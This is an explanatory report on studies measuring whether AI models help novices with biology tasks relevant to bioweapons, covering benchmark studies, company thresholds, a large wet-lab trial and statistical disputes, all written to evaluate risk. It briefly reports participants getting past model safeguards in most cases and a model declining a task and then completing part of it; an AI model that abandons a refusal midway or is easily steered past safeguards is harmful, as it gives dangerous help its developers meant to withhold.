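The Scale and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues tested people with and without AI on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the questions in six of the sets over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the two sets that required coding or long design work, and each person worked either only with AI or only without it.

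Participants had up to an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task, far more time than in OpenAI's study. Those in the AI condition could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answers against another's. Those in the control condition searched the web with Google's AI summaries turned off. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

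Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the groups' right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI, at just over 17% compared with about 5% for controls, so novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. The score without AI is about what guessing would produce on questions with four or five statements, which suggests that searching the web for an hour and a half barely helped them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

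Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. They did worse on a test of basic molecular biology techniques, scoring 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The novices could spend at least three times as long on each question as the experts, so their higher scores don't show that a novice with AI knows as much as a virologist.

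The exception among the eight sets was the longest task, a virology design problem. Controls scored 58.2% and novices with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that describes the method, and they suspect that participants therefore had to understand the right literature rather than find it. If so, much of AI's help to novices on the other sets may have been in finding the right source. But this was a single task with 15 participants, and the researchers had accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

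Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The gap may seem odd, since a novice could have pasted in the question and copied the answer.

One likely reason is that novices could not tell when the model was right. Most tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who knows no virology has little basis for choosing between two confident explanations, and may reject the correct one. Under the grading rules, a novice who takes a perfect answer from the model and changes one statement scores zero. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.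 Participants also spread their questions over many models, some of them weaker, but on most tests their scores were compared with the best model's.

Novices with AI clearly outscored the best model alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions. They scored 27.8%, and the model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online. Although the researchers stopped collecting data on the test early, the posted questions may explain some of the advantage.

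The finding that models do better alone suggests that novices could gain more from AI by trusting it more, at least on tests where the model is usually better than its user. Trusting it more might be a poor strategy in a laboratory, where following a confident mistake can waste weeks. Participants in both conditions were overconfident, and those with AI who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time.

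Safeguards seem to have been a small obstacle. In 89.6% of cases, participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely reduce misuse in realistic conditions. This conclusion goes too far, because participants were answering test questions, and some of the tests exclude the most hazardous material. Someone openly asking for help with a weapon would probably meet more resistance.

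### Planning trials inside the companies

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used many kinds of biology tests, including the VCT, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and a planning trial on acquiring a bioweapon. The planning trial was the most directly relevant to the company's threshold, which concerned help for people with basic technical backgrounds. One group of participants had the internet, and the other had both the internet and the model. Graders scored the participants' written plans against a rubric that Anthropic has not published.

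The internet-only arm scored 25%. Anthropic had decided in advance that a total uplift of five times the internet-only score would count as "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg noticed that this would require a score of 125%. If a plan can't score more than 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold could be reached.

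Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in Anthropic's trials notable. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with samples of 8 to 10 people. With so few participants, one or two unusually good plans can change the average a lot.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, for Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which reports its safety tests of the model, gives the same reason.

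The results of a very small trial are noisy and can rarely prove a risk or rule one out, so the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

OpenAI soon made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with software tools. The company says in *ChatGPT agent* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as having reached OpenAI's "High" threshold and activated the matching safeguards.

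By 2026, the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models could stand in for rare experts. One of its trials compared people working on a virology task with and without AI. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control arm to 0.68 for people using Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, where 1 appears to be a perfect score. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement is substantial, but a plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail.

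Anthropic's judgements on later models have been less clear-cut. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 but below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described Claude Fable 5 as able to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. By September, Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 as on Mythos 5, again "with some uncertainty".

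These decisions depend heavily on tests with people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold was from May, two major releases earlier.

Anthropic now manages the risk largely by controlling who gets unrestricted access to the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations must apply to use Mythos.

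SecureBio, an outside organization, has tested OpenAI's models before release. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that the model tended to discuss concepts but hold back practical detail. They thought this would limit its value to novices more than to experienced scientists. In some tests, the model declined a task and then completed part of it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that later model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

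### Secrecy and physical obstacles

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Anthropic had published the most, with ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI had published four for o3 and o4-mini. But Ho and Berg found that the companies gave so little detail about most tests other than public benchmarks that readers had to trust the reported results.

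Some of this secrecy is justified, because a rubric for marking attack plans would help an attacker improve their plan. But Ho and Berg doubt that this explains every omission, since an attacker would gain little from knowing the range of possible scores or whether testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. Companies may also have an incentive to test too lightly or underreport their findings, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Ho and Berg suggest that results from outside bodies such as UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and RAND may deserve more trust, although these testers often lack access to the newest models before release.

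Their other main criticism is that the tests miss the obstacles sceptics care about most. One is the manual side of tacit knowledge. A written test can cover the usual causes of a failed cell culture, but it can't show whether someone can keep a culture alive. Another is infrastructure, because a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg find these objections inconclusive. As they read the expert literature, virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests leave open the possibility that AI can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but are not strong evidence for it. They therefore judge that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its stronger protections for Opus 4.

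That verdict is reasonable for a decision the company could later reverse. It becomes harder to apply as models improve, because a written test cannot rule out a risk once models outscore every expert. Every capable new model would then need the stronger protections, whatever its exact results, so the tests would no longer help anyone decide which ones need them. Ho and Berg think better evidence probably requires physical trials, perhaps at regular intervals instead of for every release. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was unsure how uplift on its tests translated into real-world uplift, and said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

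## A trial with novices in a working laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site put 153 novices in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, about half of them with AI and half without. It was the largest and longest public trial of AI and laboratory skill up to that time.

### Choosing and dividing the participants

Active Site advertised for participants at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, but few had done much practical work. On a survey of laboratory experience, 84% scored 10 or less out of 30.

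The participants were not typical of the public. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. Hong and colleagues looked for traits and habits that predicted success at growing cells, and only this score clearly did. A group with lower scores would probably have succeeded less often, with or without AI.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before learning which group they would be in. The course covered general skills, such as writing prompts and spotting invented answers, and used no examples from the trial. Both groups took the course, so it can't explain any difference between them.

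An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using random numbers that NIST, the US standards agency, broadcasts publicly. Outsiders can therefore check that nobody tampered with the assignment.

The groups worked in separate spaces, on laptops and phones that Active Site supplied. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. Active Site blocked email and messaging so that participants could not get help from friends. It also blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results for the internet group. Participants had to do all their reading on the tasks during the sessions. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted using AI during the study, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

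The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the three companies whose models did best on biology benchmarks at the time. The models ran without their safety filters. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the results mostly concern older models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

### Tasks without instructions

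Participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which models how someone might build a virus from its genetic code.

To make the tasks safe, the researchers chose a virus that cannot replicate by itself and is generally considered easier to make than influenza. They also used unrelated biological materials in the different tasks, so that their results could not be combined to make something hazardous.

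For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol, definitions or lessons on the equipment. A novice attacker working alone would have no teacher either, and written instructions would have supplied much of what AI might contribute. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked within the 156 hours of laboratory time and work on several tasks at once.

The first task was harder than expected. Few people passed it at the start, so on the second day the researchers introduced a lower mark for moving on. They also let anyone who was still failing on day 10 move on.

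The assessors did not know which participants had access to AI. Each participant went by an invented name, such as "Wise Wolf", and labelled samples with a secret code. Two coordinators who had no part in the design or analysis collected the samples, and the assessors received them in batches that mixed samples from both groups. Most criteria were measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, which left little room for opinion.

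Before the participants started work, Active Site registered its main outcome as the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. It chose this demanding measure because someone who fails any of them ends up without a virus. It also planned a one-sided statistical test of whether AI helped. Such a test detects a benefit more easily than a two-sided one, but can't establish that AI made people perform worse.

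### What the participants achieved

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

So few people completed the core sequence that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759), and both rates were well below what most forecasters had expected.

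The clearest sign that AI helped came from growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet group.

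Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. This result deserves some caution because it excludes people who dropped out after being randomly assigned, and because the researchers tested each task separately without correcting for the number of tests.

AI helped with a different task from the one the researchers had expected. The simulations they used to set the trial's size assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5% for assembling DNA, but only from 53% to 58% for growing cells. In the trial, AI users did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA and noticeably better at growing cells. The result for growing cells fits poorly with a simple account of tacit knowledge. Biologists traditionally learn this skill from a mentor, by practising sterile technique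 and learning to see whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices in the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher.

Final success rates miss people who got most of the way, so Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22, the exception being the last step in assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary lists 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounts for how far each person got gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a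 typical task about 1.4-fold, with wide uncertainty.

### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but usage varied widely, and some hardly used the models at all. 40% never uploaded a photograph, although that is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in an experiment. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

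Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Still, the AI group used the models more than any single website and ran fewer web searches than the internet group, which suggests that participants found AI of some use.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the AI users were disappointed with the models and not just with the difficulty of the work.

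Their transcripts suggest one reason. The model gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but it often made mistakes in DNA assembly, where it had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the transcripts, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

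### How far the trial resembles an attack

The success rates of 5% and 7% are not estimates of an attacker's chances, because the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified the DNA work. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks of half-days, while a determined attacker might spend a year on the work.

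The comparison between the groups is more informative than either group's rate, because both worked under the same conditions. But it can't show whether AI would help with tasks the trial left out. For example, a model might be more useful to someone who has to decide what equipment to buy than to someone whose laboratory already has it.

Hong and colleagues also warn against comparing individual tasks too closely. Participants chose what to work on, and the RNA task became available only at session 23, so its low success rate may partly reflect a lack of time. They do not regard the result as a worst-case estimate either. Participants had ordinary chatbots and a short course, while a more skilled user might add specialised biology software. Newer biology systems also make fewer errors in analysing sequences.

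### Cost, staff and sponsors

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million in the post for METR, or about $12,400 per participant. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. For comparison, he estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

The comparison slightly overstates the case for trials, because a benchmark is cheap to rerun. Righetti replies that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were still worse than experts, and that most benchmarks could no longer show this within months. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, especially people good at operations.

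The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models Active Site tested. A ten-member advisory board, including experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, commented on the design, considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board. Staff from the three companies and from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design and operations.

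AI companies therefore had some influence over a test of their own products. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests and report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The blinding, the registered plan and the published analysis code also make it unlikely that a sponsor could have changed the result after the trial began. A sponsor could have had more effect earlier, by influencing the choice and difficulty of the tasks. The safest arrangement would keep funders off any board that decides whether to publish.

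### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which took three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. Each participant was allowed two attempts.

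On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four. The researchers had defined success, however, as detecting the right product in the final sample, and only two people in the internet group and three in the AI group met that standard. The final totals differ by one person on either measure, which is far too little to show that AI helped.

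The success rates also overstate what the participants could do alone. When someone in either group got stuck, an expert gave brief guidance so that as many people as possible would reach the later steps. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find problems with the method, but the guidance partly replaced the help that the study was trying to measure.

In the pilot, the researchers first gave volunteers at a laboratory bench a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk. They expected it to suit beginners, but people found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text-only o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

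From this experience, the researchers drew up requirements for a good test task. It should be safe even when someone makes a mistake, resemble something a plausible attacker would need to do, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. It should also be hard enough that few or no people succeed without AI, since otherwise AI could make little difference. Finally, people who fail at one part should still be able to attempt the next.

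Active Site's trial met most of these requirements, but it shows that a task can also be too hard. If almost nobody succeeds without AI, there is plenty of room for improvement, but a model that helps only a little will still leave almost everyone failing. Participants also had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so the trial could not show how much AI would have helped with that task among those who did not get that far.

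### More alarming findings from Britain

The UK AI Security Institute appears to have reached a different conclusion. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, it states that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

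Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the second finding as AI making people "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That misreads an odds ratio of 4.7, which is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. The examples below apply this odds ratio to three invented starting rates.

| Feasible protocols with the internet alone | With AI | Times as likely |
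|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

UK AISI does not give the actual rates with its result, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to them. Even the bottom row would be a large improvement, and the confidence interval indicates that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but UK AISI describes a narrower test. It scores AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, where any score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. It tried only selected protocols in a laboratory, to check that the scores were meaningful. A protocol that works for trained people may still fail for the novice who wrote it.

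The protocol finding is therefore consistent with the Active Site trial. Writing a protocol is computer work, and the Scale and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues also found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks.

The claim about laboratory work is harder to assess because UK AISI reports no success rate for a comparison group. Without one, the claim is about what novices can do with AI, not about uplift. In the Active Site trial, for example, 18% of novices with AI produced the virus, but so did 12% of the internet group. The link between using the model more and succeeding is also ambiguous. The model may have helped, or the most determined people may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

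UK AISI has published its method for grading the protocols that models write, but much less about its studies of people. It reports the findings of those studies without saying how many people took part, how it chose them, which models they used or how long they had. It reasonably withholds the details of its most hazardous tasks to prevent misuse, but an attacker would gain nothing from learning the size of the groups or their success rates. The institute says it aims to release more of its laboratory results. Until it does, the Active Site trial deserves more weight as evidence about hands-on work, because outsiders can check its methods.

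### Choices for a second trial

No comparable laboratory trial seems to have followed by the end of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on the 153-person trial for its laboratory evidence, and the November analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues used transcripts from the same trial. The best public evidence on novices in a laboratory therefore concerns models that were well over a year old by then.

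Anyone planning a second trial has to decide whether to repeat the first or improve it. An exact repeat with newer models would show whether AI's help had grown since 2025, and Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for one. But if success remained as rare as in 2025, the result could be just as hard to interpret. Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more successes but make the comparison with 2025 less clean. A compromise would be to keep the original tasks and preregister progress through the steps as a main outcome, so that nobody could accuse the researchers of choosing it because it favoured AI.

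Choosing participants is just as difficult. The September review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped participants more if they had more experience, but none had much. Active Site has raised the possibility of testing PhD students and of testing other skills, such as making chemicals.

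More training with AI would make participants more like a determined attacker, who would have months to learn how to get good answers, and less like the ordinary novices of the first trial. The researchers would also need to train the internet group as thoroughly in searching for information, or they could measure the effect of the training rather than the effect of AI access.

Timing is also a problem because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In the METR post, Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any particular release, to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. He also suggests a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models came out. Giving participants another model adds little to the cost, but finding out which model helped most would require a separate group for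 each model, and therefore many more people.

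## What a null or marginal result rules out

In Active Site's trial, five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, which makes this a null result. A null result does not prove that AI had no effect, because a trial can also produce one when AI does help but too few people take part, or too few succeed, to distinguish the effect from chance.

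Readers can't tell from the p-value, 0.759, which of these happened. A p-value is not the probability that AI makes no difference, and a high one can be compatible with a substantial effect.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial with 90% statistical power to detect an effect will miss that effect one time in ten. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, but both groups did far worse than the plan assumed.

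After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the internet group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The internet group's odds were 5 to 71. Doubling them to 10 to 71 gives a success rate of 12.3%, and tripling them gives 17.4%. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is also nearly a tripling of the odds.

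With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result on the test the researchers used. If ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the result would still have been null.

The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting various effects, using the conventional two-sided test at the 5% level.

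| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 69 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.9% | 1,090 |

Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group with a two-sided test, or about 250 with the one-sided test Active Site used. At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, a trial with 320 per group would cost nearly $8 million. An easier task would save most of that money, because detecting a doubling from 30% takes about an eighth as many people as detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

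### Which effects fit the result

The AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. In practice, this means the data do not clearly contradict any effect in that range, from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The same result looks more informative when expressed as a difference in percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The planning assumption was a rise of 21.6 points, and the median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it implied a rise of 15 points. Both rises are well outside the interval, but the corresponding ratios, 2.15 and 2.25, are inside the interval for the ratio. The trial therefore ruled out the expected rises in percentage points but not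 the expected proportional increases in the success rate.

If a developer had to show that AI raised novices' success on these tasks by less than 10 percentage points, the upper limit of 6.9 would be enough. But this standard is easier to meet on a hard task, because even a doubling from 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. An attacker with more time or skill might start from a higher rate, and doubling that rate would add many more successes. The ratio matters more for judging the risk from such people, and the trial left it very uncertain.

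Readers can also test a specific claim about the AI group. If each of 77 people has the same chance p of success, the chance of exactly k successes is C(77, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(77, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 77. Adding the results for k = 0 to 4 gives the chance of four or fewer successes.

| True success rate with AI | Expected successes in 77 | Chance of four or fewer |
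|---|---|---|
| 27% | 21 | About 1 in a million |
| 20% | 15 | 0.02% |
| 13.2% | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 8 | 11% |
| 6.6% | 5 | 42% |

The 27% forecast is almost certainly wrong for these participants and tasks. That alone is weak evidence about uplift, because the internet group also did worse than forecast.

A doubling is still compatible with the trial's results, despite the 2% in the third row. The 13.2% rate is a doubling only if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, which is itself an estimate based on five successes. Suppose the true rate without AI was 3%. The internet group would then have been somewhat lucky, since five or more successes in 76 would occur about 8% of the time. If AI doubled the rate to 6%, the AI group would still have had four or fewer successes about half the time. The confidence interval for the risk ratio extends past 2 because it allows for luck in both groups.

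### Combining the five tasks

Because nine completions provide so little evidence, Hong and colleagues later analysed all five tasks together. The 153 participants gave them 765 results across these tasks, of which 279 were successes.

They used a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. The model produces a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumption are right. People often interpret confidence intervals this way, but the interpretation is only correct for credible intervals.

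To combine the tasks, the researchers also had to make an assumption about how AI's effects on them are related. They used partial pooling, which assumes that the effects differ but cluster around an average. This is a compromise between assuming that AI helps equally with everything and treating its effects as unrelated, so that the result for growing cells would provide no information about assembling DNA. The fewer successes a task has, the more the model pulls its estimate towards the average. The model also gives each participant a general level of skill, so that one talented person who succeeds at four tasks does not count as four separate pieces of evidence.

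In the model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is above 1, even though the AI group completed the sequence slightly less often, because the model uses results from the individual tasks, most of which favoured the AI group. The earlier confidence interval, which was for the whole core sequence, has the same upper limit as the typical-task interval (2.62) only by coincidence.

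The tasks may not be similar enough to pool, since the models' advice was more reliable for growing cells than for assembling DNA. The data provide little evidence either way. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of their statistical model by how well each predicted results left out of the calculation, where a score closer to zero is better. Allowing for participants' skill improved the score from −362.7 to −309.0 when the tasks were linked, but linking the tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0 when skill was already included. All four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks.

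The analysis was also added after the researchers had seen the results, so it lacks the protection that pre-registration gives against picking a favourable one. Readers can't tell exactly how much to discount the analysis for this. Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by publishing their code and reporting all four versions.

A preregistered outcome gives the pooled estimate some support. Each of the last four tasks had a milestone short of full success. The AI group reached it more often in three of them, including growing cells (75% to 65%) and measuring RNA (18% to 9%), and the groups were level at 13% for producing the virus. None of these differences was significant. A modest benefit is therefore a reasonable guess, and a second trial could test it properly by preregistering the pooled analysis.

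### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

Researchers who guard too strictly against chance findings can miss a real effect. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, accused OpenAI of making this mistake in its study of GPT-4 and biological threats.

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against this by dividing the 5% among the comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each has to reach the 0.1% level to count as significant.

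The correction greatly reduces statistical power. OpenAI had about 25 people in each group. With groups of that size, a large effect (averages 0.8 standard deviations apart) has about an 87% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level but only about a one-in-three chance at the 0.1% level.

Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He said the correction is useful when researchers try many comparisons with no particular hypothesis, but OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether access to a model makes people more accurate, and answering that takes one test and no correction. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

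Marcus is mostly right on this point. His argument would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, but its report does not mention doing so. Anyone who picks out total accuracy after seeing the results has, in effect, considered the other measures too.

Some of Marcus's further evidence is weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are independent, whereas the same experts did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better biologists would tend to do better on all of them. He also notes that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would divide five high scorers at least this favourably about 17% of the time. Marcus also selected this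 comparison from several, which the correction is meant to guard against.

The study is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 without refusals helped experts write more accurate answers. OpenAI thought the model might increase experts' access to information about biological threats, so OpenAI and Marcus disagree less about the data than about how reassuring they are. Marcus wanted a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would have resolved the statistical dispute.

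### How strict to be when the feared harm is very large

Marcus also argued that even a tiny effect matters in this field, because a single team that released a pathogen as deadly as COVID-19 would cause a global disaster. OpenAI partly agreed, noting that many statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, but false negatives may be much more harmful in a test meant to warn of danger.

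Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as restricting a safe one. The developer should then restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 1% (1 ÷ 101), so waiting for a statistically significant result would make little sense.

Requiring a developer to act only on a statistically significant result can also reward weak studies, because the developer can usually avoid such a result by recruiting very few people. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier work includes an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found "no evidence of uplift" and for which they could find no reported statistical method. If four of the eight had AI, three successes among them and none among the others would still not have been significant. The comparison also gives uplift ratios from Anthropic's tests of 2.53 for Claude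 Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and classes the analysis as purely descriptive. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether the difference between the two models is more than chance.

The argument from high stakes has a serious weakness, however. If any possible effect justifies restricting a model, no trial result could clear it, so there would be no point in running the trial. The same reasoning would justify restricting search engines and biology textbooks. False alarms also do harm, as when filters block legitimate research. Without a fixed standard, a company that wants to release a model can explain away a worrying gain, and a critic can exaggerate a trivial one.

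A better approach is to keep a fixed significance threshold but choose it by weighing the harm from each kind of error. The 5% level is only a convention. If a developer accepted a 20% risk of a false alarm, a one-sided trial would need about 115 people per group, instead of 250 at the 5% level, for the same 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. At the 20% level, Active Site's main outcome would still have been null, but growing cells (p = 0.059) and producing the virus (p = 0.192) would both have counted as alarms. The developer would have to name the decisive outcome in advance, because five independent tests at that level would produce at least one false alarm about two-thirds of the time.

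A regulator could instead base the decision on the interval, requiring the developer to show that its upper limit lies below some agreed effect. Small trials produce wide intervals, so developers would have a reason to run large ones. If the agreed limit had been a doubling of the success rate, the Active Site trial would not have cleared the models it tested, because its interval extended to 2.62.

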